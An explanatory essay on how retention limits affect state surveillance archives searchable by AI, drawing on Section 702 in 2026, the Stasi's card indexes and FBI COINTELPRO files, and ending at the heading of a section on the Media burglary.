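# Retention limits on state surveillance archives that AI can search

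## What a surveillance archive is and what a retention limit does

A surveillance archive is a body of records about people that a state has collected, or has ordered companies to keep, and can search later. It may hold emails, police files, informers' reports or metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content, such as who called whom and when. A retention limit is a rule that sets a maximum time for keeping such records, or that requires an agency to review regularly whether it still needs them. The maximum time is called the retention period, and it runs from a stated event, often the day of collection. Expiry is automatic deletion when the period ends, unless an exception applies.

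Governments build these archives for purposes that many citizens accept at the time, such as catching spies or solving murders. But years later, a new government can search lawfully collected records for a different purpose. The people in those records had no reason to be careful when they wrote a message or joined a group. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, and the FBI, under its covert programme COINTELPRO, both used stored files against political opponents, and both needed a great many people to find and read those files. AI retrieval, meaning search in which machine-learning models transcribe, match, rank or summarise stored records, removes much of that labour. The amount of material still stored therefore matters more than it used to.

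### Five steps from a message to its use

Suppose that in 2025 a woman in Detroit emails a cousin in Beirut through an American email company, and that a US intelligence agency has the cousin's address on its target list. The agency obtains a copy of the email (collection) and keeps it (retention). Software then files the copy under names, addresses and words, so that a searcher can find the message from any of them. Any structure that allows this is an index, and building it is indexing. In 2029 an official searches for the woman's name, or a program searches for ten thousand names overnight. Each individual search is a query. The final stage is use, when someone opens an investigation, refuses a permit or gives the email to a friendly newspaper. The woman usually doesn't learn of any of this until then.

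Safeguards act on different steps in this sequence. Interception warrants and rules about whom an agency may target act on collection. Retention limits act on retention. Bans on making faces searchable and rules that keep databases separate act on indexing. Supervisor approval, warrants to search what the agency already holds, and search logs act on the query. Rules of evidence and bans on passing information to other departments act on use. Minimization is harder to place because the term covers rules that limit what an agency collects, keeps, shows and shares about people who are not its target.

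In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, applies to a query separately from the original collection. The case went back to the trial court, which held in 2025 that a query for an American requires a warrant. The judge reasoned from an earlier Supreme Court ruling that police who have lawfully seized a phone still need a warrant to look through it. The question is still open, however. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance takes a different view.

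Safeguards on queries can greatly reduce searches of an archive without deleting anything from it. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans' data in one large intelligence store in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94 per cent, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The number can also go back up, as it did in 2025, when it rose by about a third from 5,518 the year before. The intelligence director's office described that rise as slight.

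### The arithmetic of retention

If *r* records arrive each day and an agency keeps each one for *R* days, then once the archive has been running for longer than *R* days, it holds *r* × *R* records, because as many expire each day as arrive. If the government turns hostile on day *T*, it can reach only the records that arrived between *T* − *R* and *T*.

In the table, an archive takes in one million records a day, and a government that intends to go after its critics takes office on 1 January 2030. The last column concerns a person who does something recordable, such as writing to a dissident abroad, at random times but on average once every two years. It gives the chance that at least one such record is still on file, which is 1 − e^(−*R*/2), where *R* is the retention limit in years.

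| Retention period | Records held | Oldest record in reach | Chance that the person is on file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | about 183 million | 1 July 2029 | 22% |
| One year | 365 million | 1 January 2029 | 39% |
| Six years | about 2.19 billion | 1 January 2024 | 95% |

The stock grows in proportion to the period, so six years means twelve times as many records as six months. The last column does not grow in proportion, and it is probably more important. Under a short limit, most people with an occasional contact of this sort are absent from the archive on any given day, while under a six-year limit nearly all of them are in it. Where governments serve four-year terms, a six-year period also lets a new government look through everything its opponents wrote during its predecessor's entire term, when they may have thought themselves safe.

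Investigators can read the same column as an argument for keeping records longer. An analyst who learns today that a man is a foreign agent wants to know whom he contacted over the past six years, and a six-month archive will usually be no help. No value of *R* can give an honest analyst that history while denying it to a hostile government, because both search the same records.

After day *T*, the fate of the older records depends on whether the new government obeys the old rule. If it does, the records from before its arrival are deleted at a rate of one day's worth per day, and the last of them is deleted on 1 July 2030 under the six-month limit or on 1 January 2036 under the six-year one. But a hostile government has an obvious reason to suspend deletion in its first week, and it can then keep all the remaining records for as long as it likes. The only reliable protection is therefore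 the deletion that took place before *T*. This gives retention limits an advantage over rules about queries, which must hold when the people in charge want to break them.

The formula makes real archives look more limited than they are, partly because it ignores exceptions. Suppose the limit is one year but agencies may keep 2 per cent of records indefinitely, and the archive is twenty years old. It then holds about 358 days' worth of inflow in ordinary records and another 146 in exempt ones. That is 38 per cent more than it would hold without the exemption, and some of the records are twenty years old. The exempt records are also likely to be ones an official marked as interesting.

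The event that starts the retention period can also weaken the limit. If each new entry in a person's file restarts the six-year period for the whole file, someone who attracts one entry every five years never leaves the archive.

An archive can also hold derived data, which is anything an agency computes from a record, such as a summary, a chart of someone's contacts, a trained model or an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, face or voice, with similar items getting similar numbers. If the email from Detroit expires in 2026 but a summary of it stays until 2035, the retention period that matters to the woman is ten years.

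### Records that companies keep for the state

In the archives described so far, the agency holds its own copies, and its staff can search them without asking anyone outside. States also order companies to keep data and then request parts of it. A phone company might have to store all its customers' call records for a year in case the police want some of them. Lawyers call this general and indiscriminate retention when the order covers the metadata of all users, with no link to suspicion, place or group. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which applies EU law, has ruled on it repeatedly.

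A law that requires companies to retain data sets the minimum time they must keep it, whereas a retention limit on an agency's own archive sets a maximum. A law can do both by requiring storage for a year and deletion afterward. The same retention period lets a hostile government search equally far back whether companies or an agency hold the data, provided it can make the companies comply with its requests.

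When a company holds the data, the agency has to send it a request, which the company can record or challenge in court. This also tends to slow bulk searches, since the agency cannot run a new AI model over data it does not have. Much of that benefit ends once the agency receives an extract, because the agency's own retention period then begins. If a company must keep a call record for one year, and the police obtain it on the last day and may hold it for six more years, the record is seven years old when it expires.

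A company cannot hand over data it never stored. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could provide only the time an account was created and the date it last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. A retention order aimed at such services would create an archive of user data that they do not currently keep.

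### Section 702

The email to Beirut would have entered the archive under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008. It lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes how agencies will choose targets, minimise information about Americans and run queries. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves it for up to a year. The government can then direct companies to help it collect the communications of non-Americans whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. The intelligence director's office estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

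The government collects Americans' messages when they communicate with a foreigner it is targeting, which officials call incidental collection. Critics and supporters of Section 702 describe this similarly. EPIC, a privacy group that wants reform, writes in *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) that Americans' communications are captured in the course of targeting foreigners. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants the law renewed, and his fact sheet (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2026) adds that a target may also be talking about an American. The two sides disagree about whether the FBI and other agencies may search the collected messages for an American by name without a warrant.

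Separating collection from searches helps reconcile competing claims about the value of Section 702. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the government attributes more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information from Section 702. That figure measures the value of collecting from foreigners. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the programme's main watchdog, found in 2023 that agencies had not shown searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall.

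Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but collection continues under a transition clause that keeps existing court orders and directives in force until they expire. The latest order is secret, but it lasts a year, and a letter in the Senate record, reproduced on congress.wiki (2026), dates it to 17 March 2026. Companies have little room to refuse. Yahoo tried in 2008, after an earlier law had lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply; a company that refused now would face fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Losing the power to collect would not by itself delete the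 data already stored.

Much of the politics of the lapse concerned who would control the searches. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported in June that Democrats turned against an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office. The records had not changed since the week before. Some of that support had returned by November. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the new Democratic majorities take their seats in January. Himes wanted renewal done by then because Congress would afterwards renew "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers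 Before New Congress*, that they would oppose renewal in the old Congress without major reforms. The matter was still undecided on 7 December. Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reported that dozens of House members from both parties were then urging their leaders to give renewal a separate vote.

One of the bills before Congress would extend the law unchanged. Another would limit queries by requiring a warrant to search the archive for an American, and would limit collection by narrowing the set of companies that must cooperate. The warrant requirement would protect the woman in Detroit but not her cousin, because it covers only Americans, while deleting the email would protect them both.

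### Three proposed remedies

Expiry would delete records automatically after a fixed period, so that a later government has less to search. Minimization would keep information about people who are not targets out of the archive, or hide it from most searchers and restrict its sharing. Access logging would record each search and each record opened, along with who did it, when and the reason they gave, so that someone else can check.

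Logging is already part of the American debate. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) promotes a renewal bill that would require the government to keep records of sensitive queries, with inspector general reviews twice a year. The value of this requirement depends on the reviewers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be an obvious outside reviewer, but Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in August that the board is too depleted to issue new critical oversight reports.

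## How the Stasi found people in its files

The Stasi, formally East Germany's Ministry for State Security (1950–1990), kept its surveillance archive mainly on paper. To look someone up, a clerk usually went to a cabinet and pulled out a card.

In January 1986, Captain Krauße, a Stasi officer in the city of Erfurt, drew up an order about seven employees of the West German carmaker Audi. An informer with the cover name Robert had told him that they would arrive on 27 January to inspect a line of presses that a local factory had built. They were two electricians, two fitters, two machine setters and a foreman, and Krauße recorded no suspicion against any of them. His order, now in the online collection of Stasi records called the Stasi-Mediathek, still listed eight measures. The first was to obtain the visitors' personal details, and the second was to look them up in the central card indexes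 and two computer systems, and then to register them. Other measures included more frequent meetings with two informers during the visit and an approach to a contact at the hotel's reception desk.

### From a name to a file

Department XII ran the central indexes and the archive, and it searched them only when an operational unit asked. A clerk began with the F 16, the index of persons. At headquarters, clerks filed its cards by the sound of the surname, so they would still find a Meier whom an informer had reported as Mayer. According to a guide to the indexes in the Stasi-Mediathek, each card held the person's name, place and date of birth, workplace, the date of registration and the unit responsible. If the person had no card, the central search ended.

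If a person had a card in the name index, it gave a registration number. The clerk looked up that number in a second index, the F 22, which had a card for each case. An F 22 card gave the type of case, its cover name and the unit in charge, but not the person's name. The clerk could then find the file, which was in the archive if the case was closed and with the responsible officer if it was still running. Archivists use the same route today. The Bundesarchiv's *Sources in the Federal Archives*, a guide for researchers, describes how the matching numbers on the two cards lead to the archived file.

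A third index, the F 77, listed cover names. It helped an officer with a report from "Robert" find the case the report belonged to.

| Index | Order of the cards | What a clerk could find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F 16 | Surname, by sound | Registration number and responsible unit |
| F 22 | Registration number | Type of case, cover name and the way to the file |
| F 77 | Cover name | Registration number |
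| M index | Name of the correspondent | People with whom that person exchanged letters |

The M index came from the postal control department. Its officers wore postal uniforms and worked in hidden rooms inside the 15 main sorting offices, where they compared passing letters with boards of wanted names and addresses. They also filed the links they noticed between senders and recipients. An officer could use this metadata archive to learn whom somebody wrote to without opening an envelope.

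The Stasi could also search its files by subject. The Leipzig office had punched cards with headings such as "human rights", some of which appear in the Bundesarchiv's catalogue entry *Sichtlochkarteikarten*. Each position on such a card stands for one record, and a hole there means the heading applies to that record. A clerk could lay two cards on top of each other and hold them to the light to see which records fell under both headings.

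The ministry allowed only one active registration per person, to stop two units from working on the same target. Krauße could therefore look up whether another unit had already registered one of the visitors.

### Secrecy inside the ministry

An F 16 card showed that the Stasi had registered a person, but not whether he was its target or its informer. The F 22 card gave the type of case and the cover name without identifying him. The Stasi could give an employee access to only one index, and a single leaked card revealed little.

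Finding a name from a registration number was slow. An employee who had the number but no access to the file would have had to go through the F 16 card by card. At one card a second, eight hours a day, five million cards would take about 174 working days. A database can sort the same records by number almost at once, so much of this protection depended on the cards being paper.

The separation extended to everyday paperwork. On a form that accompanied intelligence reports, officers gave the source's reliability, registration number and cover name, according to instructions in the Stasi-Mediathek. In Dresden the Stasi paid 124 covert full-time collaborators and registered them internally by identity number and cover name. Only the officers who ran them knew their real names, according to a citizens' committee's analysis that GVOON (1992) reproduces.

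### How large it was

In 1989, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people, according to *The Lives of Others* by Jedlitschka (2012), an archivist of the Stasi records. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants, while the KGB had one for every 595 inhabitants of the Soviet Union.

The central F 16 index covered about six million people, including roughly a million West Germans. Jedlitschka also puts it at around five million cards. The two estimates do not quite match, but either is very large for a country of East Germany's size. People could be in the index without being suspects. In the early years the Stasi registered only enemies, secret collaborators and people it had arrested, but by the end it had about 30 kinds of registration. One of these, the "security case" that Krauße ordered for the Audi visitors, could cover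 several hundred people at once simply because they had come into a unit's area of responsibility.

The surviving records fill 111 kilometres of shelves. The Stasi Records Archive counts about 51 kilometres that Department XII had already archived and 60 kilometres that citizens found in officers' rooms when they occupied the buildings in 1989 and 1990. The index cards take up about 12 kilometres and come from some 5,700 separate indexes. Many units kept their own, so an officer searching the central index could miss a good deal. The records in the officers' rooms had no table of contents or finding aids when archivists took them over, and before 1989 officers probably learned what a colleague knew mainly by asking.

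### Computers

Erich Mielke, the minister, told senior officers in 1967 that he planned to install modern computers. The Stasi tested French machines, chose Siemens ones from West Germany and later moved to East German models. During the 1970s it put the F 16 card index into a database, which made searches faster but added no information beyond what was on the cards.

The central personal database, or ZPDB, was a more ambitious system, designed to link people to events, objects, vehicles and each other. Work started in the early 1970s, but the system did not really run until 1981, and by the end it had about 200 staff posts. In late November 1989 it held entries on 1.32 million people, less than a quarter of the number in the F 16, along with 417,000 events or circumstances, 392,000 pointers to contacts and 101,000 vehicles. The Stasi still based its work on card indexes and paper files.

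Data entry was probably the main reason. The database could not process a written report, so an employee had to read it and translate it into fixed categories, and later queries could not find anything the employee had left out. The ministry issued a thesaurus for these categories in 1980, which the Bundesarchiv catalogues as *Thesaurus Zentraldatei der Zentralen Personendatenbank des MfS*. The Bundesarchiv's *Erfassung von Personen in der ZPDB* lists informers' reports, copies of private letters and the record of an interrogation among the source material in Leipzig.

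From January 1984, the Stasi also had full access to the police's population database. The database had more than 60 fields for each resident of the country. Besides addresses, the police recorded rejected applications to emigrate, travel bans and connections with foreigners. They kept the records of people who died or moved abroad. The database's main key was the same identity number that replaced the names of covert staff in Dresden, so anyone with access to both systems could, in principle, look up those names. After 1990, the authorities cut the database down to ordinary registration data, used it to set up local registers in the new federal states and dissolved it at the end of 1992.

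The other system on Krauße's list was SOUD, a database of supposed enemies that the Soviet bloc shared and the KGB ran in Moscow. The main account is the German government's answer to members of parliament, the Bundestag's *System der vereinigten Erfassung von Informationen über den Gegner (SOUD)* (1991). According to the members' question, nine services set up SOUD at the end of 1979 to protect the 1980 Moscow Olympics. They were still adding people almost a decade after the Games. The 15 categories ranged from terrorists and spies to accredited Western journalists, and the largest group from East Germany was about 20,600 people whom socialist states had expelled or barred from entry.

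By November 1989 the Stasi had submitted entries on about 74,800 people for the database, on paper forms that couriers carried to Moscow. The figures for each category add up to about 10,000 fewer. The government thought it highly likely that the missing entries had been deleted because the person had died or passed a set age, or nobody had confirmed the original grounds for entry. So even this system seems to have had a kind of retention limit, presumably to keep the database accurate and usable. Duplicates of the entry forms remained in Berlin.

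### What the files were for

Much of the use of the files was routine. From 1955 the Stasi systematically checked managers in the economy. Its county offices carried out security vetting and had a large say in who could travel abroad, for work or privately. Such decisions require little reading, because an official checking for anything against an applicant may need only a card and a short reply from the responsible unit.

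In the first years after 1949, the party used trials with coached witnesses, forced confessions and sometimes death sentences, including against school pupils who had distributed leaflets. During the 1950s the Stasi gradually moved to covert methods, although long prison sentences continued, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. The covert methods depended on detailed knowledge of a person's life, which the earlier trials had not required.

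Directive 1/76, issued in 1976, set the procedure for cases against political opponents. A case usually opened with a tip about a possible offence under East German law. Officers then made enquiries about the person's family, friends and colleagues and collected further information. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, they used this to write a plan of measures, which could include *Zersetzung* (literally "decomposition"), covert interference intended to demoralise people into giving up political activity. The directive recommended damaging someone's reputation with a mixture of true, checkable facts and credible false ones, and arranging failures at work. A file was useful for both because it contained the true facts and showed where a person was vulnerable. Jedlitschka notes that surveillance files often contain proof of such interference, including removal from jobs.

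The Stasi kept one case, "Sportverräter" (sports traitors), open for 25 years and used it to pursue 63 people who had left East Germany between 1960 and 1987, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

Over the years the Stasi gathered about nine kilometres of documents from Nazi Germany, originally from some 5,300 bodies, and its officers searched them for material on West German politicians. One target was Theodor Oberländer, the minister for refugees and displaced persons since 1953. The Stasi used the files in a propaganda campaign over his past, and he had to leave office in 1960, which Jedlitschka calls a big success for the campaign. The records were by then at least fifteen years old, and the state that produced them no longer existed.

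The Stasi tried the same against Heinrich Lübke, West Germany's president from 1959 to 1969, but he documented that it had manipulated the files. Some West German officials had taken part in Nazi crimes or held high positions under Hitler, so the campaigns could use true accusations as well as doctored ones. The genuine documents made the forgeries easier to believe. Limiting what the Stasi could collect would not have protected either man, because another government had collected the records.

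### Whether the Stasi collected more than it could read

Jedlitschka rejects the common explanation that the Stasi collapsed because it had more paper than it could handle. He argues that its system for managing information worked extremely well until the end, and that the ageing party leadership was at fault for reacting too late to the Stasi's reports and giving it no clear goals. He draws on work by the historians Jens Gieseke, Daniela Münkel and Walter Süß. His judgement is qualitative, though, and a count of unread reports would be better evidence.

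An informer called "Paule" told the Stasi in advance about the meeting that founded New Forum, an opposition movement. About 25 people met on the weekend of 9 and 10 September 1989 at the home of Katja Havemann, whom the Stasi already knew. Stasi officers watched the meeting and did not intervene. By 13 September the Potsdam office had written a report that named first signatories from its district. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi had no idea how far the initiative would go. The Berlin Wall opened less than two months later. No backlog delayed the information in this case, but the Stasi itself misjudged the movement, so the party leadership does not bear all the blame.

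The popular explanation also confuses two different tasks. The card indexes were good for looking up a person whose name an officer already had. They were much worse for discovering something nobody had thought to ask about, such as how quickly scattered groups across the country might join together, so a secret police force can be efficient at looking people up and still fail to foresee a revolution.

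A shortage of readers limited the Stasi, mostly by restricting what entered its archive. All mail passed through the control points, but officers opened only the letters they had picked out by address or outward appearance. They normally had to return letters to the post office within twelve hours. By October 1989 postal control alone employed 2,192 officers. The ZPDB's modest coverage suggests the same limit, because each entry took someone's time. However, the Stasi had enough staff to do great harm to people it was already targeting.

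### The lasting effects of informers

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) measured the long-term effects of the Stasi's informers in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*. Simply comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people were already discontented or distrustful.

The economists got around this by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These neighbours lived under the same national policies, because almost all political decisions came from Berlin and the 15 districts merely carried them out. But they could have quite different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office had full responsibility for securing its own territory, and the density of informers differed considerably between districts. The study also uses only the part of a county's informer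 density that the average of the other counties in its district predicts, which removes the effect of recruitment decisions that reflected conditions in that one county.

The outcomes come mainly from a large household survey after reunification. The results are for an increase of one standard deviation in informer density, which is a little more than a third of the average:

- Trust in strangers was lower by 0.1 of a standard deviation, and a measure of how people respond to others' behaviour worsened by 0.18.
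- Monthly income was lower by 84 euros.
- The share of time that people spent unemployed was higher by 1.4 percentage points.

People in the more heavily watched counties were also less politically engaged and less often self-employed. The loss of trust appeared before the economic losses, so it may have contributed to them. Differences in education seem to account for much of the economic effect. Lichter and colleagues again reported persistently lower trust in the version they published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021.

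The design works only if nothing else important changes at the district borders. That is plausible, since officials drew the borders hastily and unsystematically in 1952 and the districts disappeared after reunification. An older cultural divide could still have mattered where a district border followed the boundary of a former province, but Lichter and colleagues found larger effects where both sides had belonged to the same province, the opposite of what such a divide would produce. Local party officials may also have differed in ways that the data do not capture, but this would bias the results only if those differences were correlated with the number of informers.

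However, the study counts informers, not files. People may have lost trust because a friend or colleague could be reporting on them, whether or not anyone kept the report. The results are good evidence that this kind of surveillance does lasting damage, but they do not show how much of that damage shorter retention would have prevented.

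## How FBI files were used in COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, was a set of covert FBI operations against political groups inside the United States between 1956 and 1971. They targeted the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black civil rights and nationalist organisations, and the student New Left. A field office proposed each action in a memorandum, and headquarters approved or refused it. When the Justice Department reviewed the programme in 1974, it counted 3,247 proposals, of which the FBI had carried out 2,370, or about three a week.

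Unlike the Stasi, the FBI worked in a country with contested elections and independent courts. Neither stopped COINTELPRO, mainly because so few people outside the FBI knew about it. A target who lost a job or a marriage had no reason to suspect the government, and so had no case to take to court. Elections changed the president, but J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and controlled its files from 1924 until he died in 1972.

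The best evidence comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee that Frank Church of Idaho chaired in 1975 and 1976. It questioned some 800 witnesses and obtained about 110,000 pages of documents. Its main report on domestic spying is *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The committee deliberately concentrated on problem areas, so its cases are not a representative sample of FBI agents' daily work.

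### Looking up a name

The FBI's General Name Index was the counterpart of the Stasi's F 16. A clerk who looked up a name found the numbers of any files about that person and of pages in other people's files that mentioned the name, so the FBI could find information about people it had never investigated. Headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. A typical file covered more than one person or group, so the number of people was larger still. Under a procedure called "Do Not File", the FBI kept papers on its own break-ins out of the index.

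People could end up in FBI files just for attending a meeting or belonging to a student group. One informer's report on the women's liberation movement listed every woman who attended meetings. In 1970, FBI headquarters ordered investigations of all members of Students for a Democratic Society and of every Black Student Union, whether or not it had been involved in disorder. A former head of FBI intelligence explained that the information would be useful if any of these students ever applied for a government job. By that reasoning, the FBI would need to keep the files for a student's entire working life.

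Officials elsewhere in government could ask the FBI for a "name check". They sent a name by post, clerks searched the index, and agents summarised what they found. President Johnson asked for checks on senators who opposed the Vietnam War and on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964. Hoover wrote to the White House about Goldwater's staff a week before the election. Hoover also volunteered material. According to the Church Committee, he sent one of Johnson's aides a summary of the FBI's information on a playwright who had satirised the president. A former FBI official testified that Hoover would ask for everything in the files on a person, receive perhaps 25 pages and pass them to the White House and the attorney general.

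In 1960 a human relations council in Knoxville, Tennessee, accused the FBI of racial discrimination. The FBI ran name checks on the council's board and sent the attorney general the results, which included derogatory personal allegations and political affiliations going back to the late 1930s. Under a six-year retention limit, the FBI would have had no records from before 1954 to send.

The same procedure also helped prevent a murder. The Secret Service asked the FBI to check people who wanted press passes for the visit of a foreign head of state. FBI files linked one of them to violent groups, which led to a search that found weapons and other evidence of an assassination plot. The committee took this account from an FBI memorandum and did not give the age of the record, so it is unclear whether a retention limit would have deleted it.

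### The Security Index

The FBI also listed people to arrest in an emergency, a practice that began before Hoover became director. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describe an index of suspect aliens that the FBI's predecessor had drawn up by March 1917, just before the United States entered the First World War. The bureau's chief wanted to arrest 98 of them as soon as war began. His list also included 367 people whom the bureau had already cleared of specific offences.

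Hoover started a new detention list in 1939. Attorney General Francis Biddle reviewed it in 1943, concluded that nobody could reliably grade people by how dangerous they were, and told Hoover to stop using it. Hoover renamed the list the Security Index and told his agents to keep it confidential.

A field office proposed each name on the list, usually because of the person's membership or activity in a group the FBI considered subversive. Headquarters then approved a card with the details agents would need to make an arrest. No court took part. In 1950 Congress passed an emergency detention law that gave detainees a hearing and set narrower criteria, but the FBI and the Justice Department privately agreed to keep using their wider ones. According to an internal memorandum of December 1954, the list included at least 26,000 people.

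The FBI tightened its criteria in 1955 and roughly halved the index, but field offices kept the cancelled cards in case they wanted to reconsider those people in an emergency. They were to destroy a card only if the person became an informer or had plainly broken with the movement. The FBI also kept a second list, later called the Reserve Index, with a section for teachers, writers, lawyers and others who might influence the public. It put Martin Luther King in that section in May 1962.

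The 1955 review did little to limit retention because it covered only the Security Index. The FBI removed people who passed the review from that list but kept their records. After Congress repealed the detention law in 1971, the FBI obtained the attorney general's approval to keep a list under another name, the Administrative Index.

### From the files to an operation

Many COINTELPRO actions needed only a few facts from a file. The St. Louis office sent an activist's husband an anonymous letter accusing her of infidelity. To do this, it had to know that she was married and where her husband lived. The office reported in 1970 that the letter had "contributed very strongly" to the end of the marriage. Agents in San Diego falsely accused a draft counsellor of being an FBI informer, and his friends shunned him. In Chicago, the FBI wrote to the leader of a violent street gang that the Black Panthers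 planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. The field offices had an interest in claiming success, and the Church Committee accepted that it is sometimes hard to prove what caused a target's misfortunes.

The operation against King grew out of a long search for Communists around him. When one field office concluded that one of his advisers was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters replied that there was no substantial evidence that the man was anti-Communist either, and told the office to continue investigating.

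In August 1963 the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division reported that Communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement had been an "obvious failure". Hoover disagreed, and within days, after King's speech at the March on Washington, the division called King the most dangerous and effective black leader in the country. Hoover later told Congress that Communist influence on the movement was "vitally important". The Church Committee found no significant change in the facts between the division's two assessments. William Sullivan, who ran the division, told the committee, "The facts by themselves are not too meaningful." A large file makes it easier to justify a conclusion an official has already reached, since it usually contains something the official can quote.

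Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King's home and office in October 1963, and agents began hiding microphones in his hotel rooms in January 1964. According to a memorandum that February, the aim was to collect information about the private activities of King and his advisers in order to "completely discredit" them. FBI staff made a tape from the hotel recordings and mailed it to King in November 1964 with an anonymous note, which he and his advisers understood as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. One agent testified that the tape was meant to destroy King's marriage.

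The FBI used the written material more widely, to try to turn members of Congress, churches, universities, journalists and foreign heads of state against King. Officials also condensed it into a paper on communism and the civil rights movement, which they sent around the government in October 1963. Robert Kennedy had the paper recalled, but the FBI circulated a new version late in 1964, after he had left office. Although the recall had removed other departments' copies, the FBI still had the files and could write the paper again.

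A retention limit would have done little to protect King from the tape. Agents made the recordings from January onwards and mailed the tape in November, so a one-year limit would have left them everything they used, and they could have made more. Requiring a judge's warrant for the microphones would probably have helped him much more. The Knoxville name checks are better evidence for retention limits, because the FBI drew on material more than twenty years old that it could not have collected again.

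The FBI kept its material on King after his murder in 1968, and in 1969 its officials considered briefing members of Congress against a proposed holiday in his honour. In 1977 a federal judge ordered the FBI to hand the tapes and transcripts to the National Archives, to be sealed for fifty years, until 31 January 2027.

### Archives at other agencies

The FBI was one of several agencies with archives of this kind. The table gives the Church Committee's counts.

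| Agency | Material | Period | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI | Letters opened and photographed in eight cities | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 |
| CIA | Letters opened and photographed | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 |
| CIA | Computer index of names from the mail programme | 1953–1973 | Nearly 1.5 million names |
| CIA | Operation CHAOS computer index | 1967–1973 | About 300,000 people |
| NSA | Private telegrams from three companies | 1947–1975 | Millions |
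| Army | People with intelligence files | mid-1960s–1971 | About 100,000 |
| Tax service | Files on individuals and groups | 1969–1973 | More than 11,000 |

Operation CHAOS was a CIA search for foreign influence on American protest movements. The agency created separate files on about 7,200 Americans, and its index had roughly forty names for each American with a file. Most of the people in the index were presumably included because they appeared in material about someone else. The CIA's mail index had about six names for every letter the agency opened, probably in large part because it also photographed the outsides of many more envelopes. The mail index was similar to the Stasi's M index of correspondents, but computerised.

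The National Security Agency got telegrams from telegraph companies under a secret arrangement. By the 1960s some of them arrived on magnetic tape, and a computer could pick out messages that mentioned a name on a watch list. This removed one of the two kinds of labour that limited the Stasi, because clerks no longer had to find those messages, although analysts still had to read them.

A retention limit on one of these archives would have left copies elsewhere. The FBI stopped opening mail in 1966 but kept receiving the results of the CIA's mail-opening programme. Even within the CIA, personal information was spread over many offices. The Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed in 1975 to examine the agency's domestic activities, described a central name index in one directorate, separate project files in its divisions, and biographical files held by the security, personnel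 and medical staff.

### Information that outlasted its purpose

The Church Committee headed one part of its summary "Too Much Information Is Collected For Too Long". Its clearest example is the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that the FBI investigated for more than 25 years to see whether it had connections with the Communist Party. In the first year, 1941, a report noted the NAACP's "strong tendency" to avoid Communist activities, and nothing the FBI found later contradicted this. The FBI also watched the Socialist Workers Party for over three decades while admitting that the party had committed no crimes.

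The whole system also outlasted its wartime purpose. Hoover said the government could end or greatly reduce its wartime domestic intelligence work when the emergency was over. According to the Church Committee's *Domestic Intelligence in the Cold War Era*, the government did neither after 1945, and the wartime programmes became the model for the following decades.

FBI officials argued that they needed domestic intelligence investigations to anticipate violence. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined a sample of the 17,528 such investigations of individuals in 1974. It estimated that 1.3 per cent led to a conviction and that about 2 per cent gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, mostly lawful activity such as speeches and meetings. The FBI objected that these figures left out investigations of groups, and GAO replied that its sample of group files had generally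 shown no advance knowledge of violence either. Informers did reveal a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks, but these successes came from current reporting by people inside the groups and do little to justify keeping files for decades.

The committee wanted Congress to pass a law confining the FBI to the investigation of conduct rather than ideas or associations. It also made recommendations about storage:

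- The FBI should keep information only if it was relevant to the purpose of an investigation.
- When an investigation meant to prevent terrorism or spying ended, the FBI should seal or destroy information that identified Americans, unless another authorised investigation needed it.
- Agencies should seal or destroy what they had already obtained illegally.

The committee's proposed retention period would have started when an investigation closed, and it would have been close to zero. Such a rule has no effect if the investigation never closes, as with the NAACP. So the committee also proposed ending full preventive investigations after one year unless the attorney general found compelling reasons to extend them. The proposal was weaker in allowing files to be sealed instead of destroyed, because a government willing to break the rules can open a sealed file.

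### The burglary in Media

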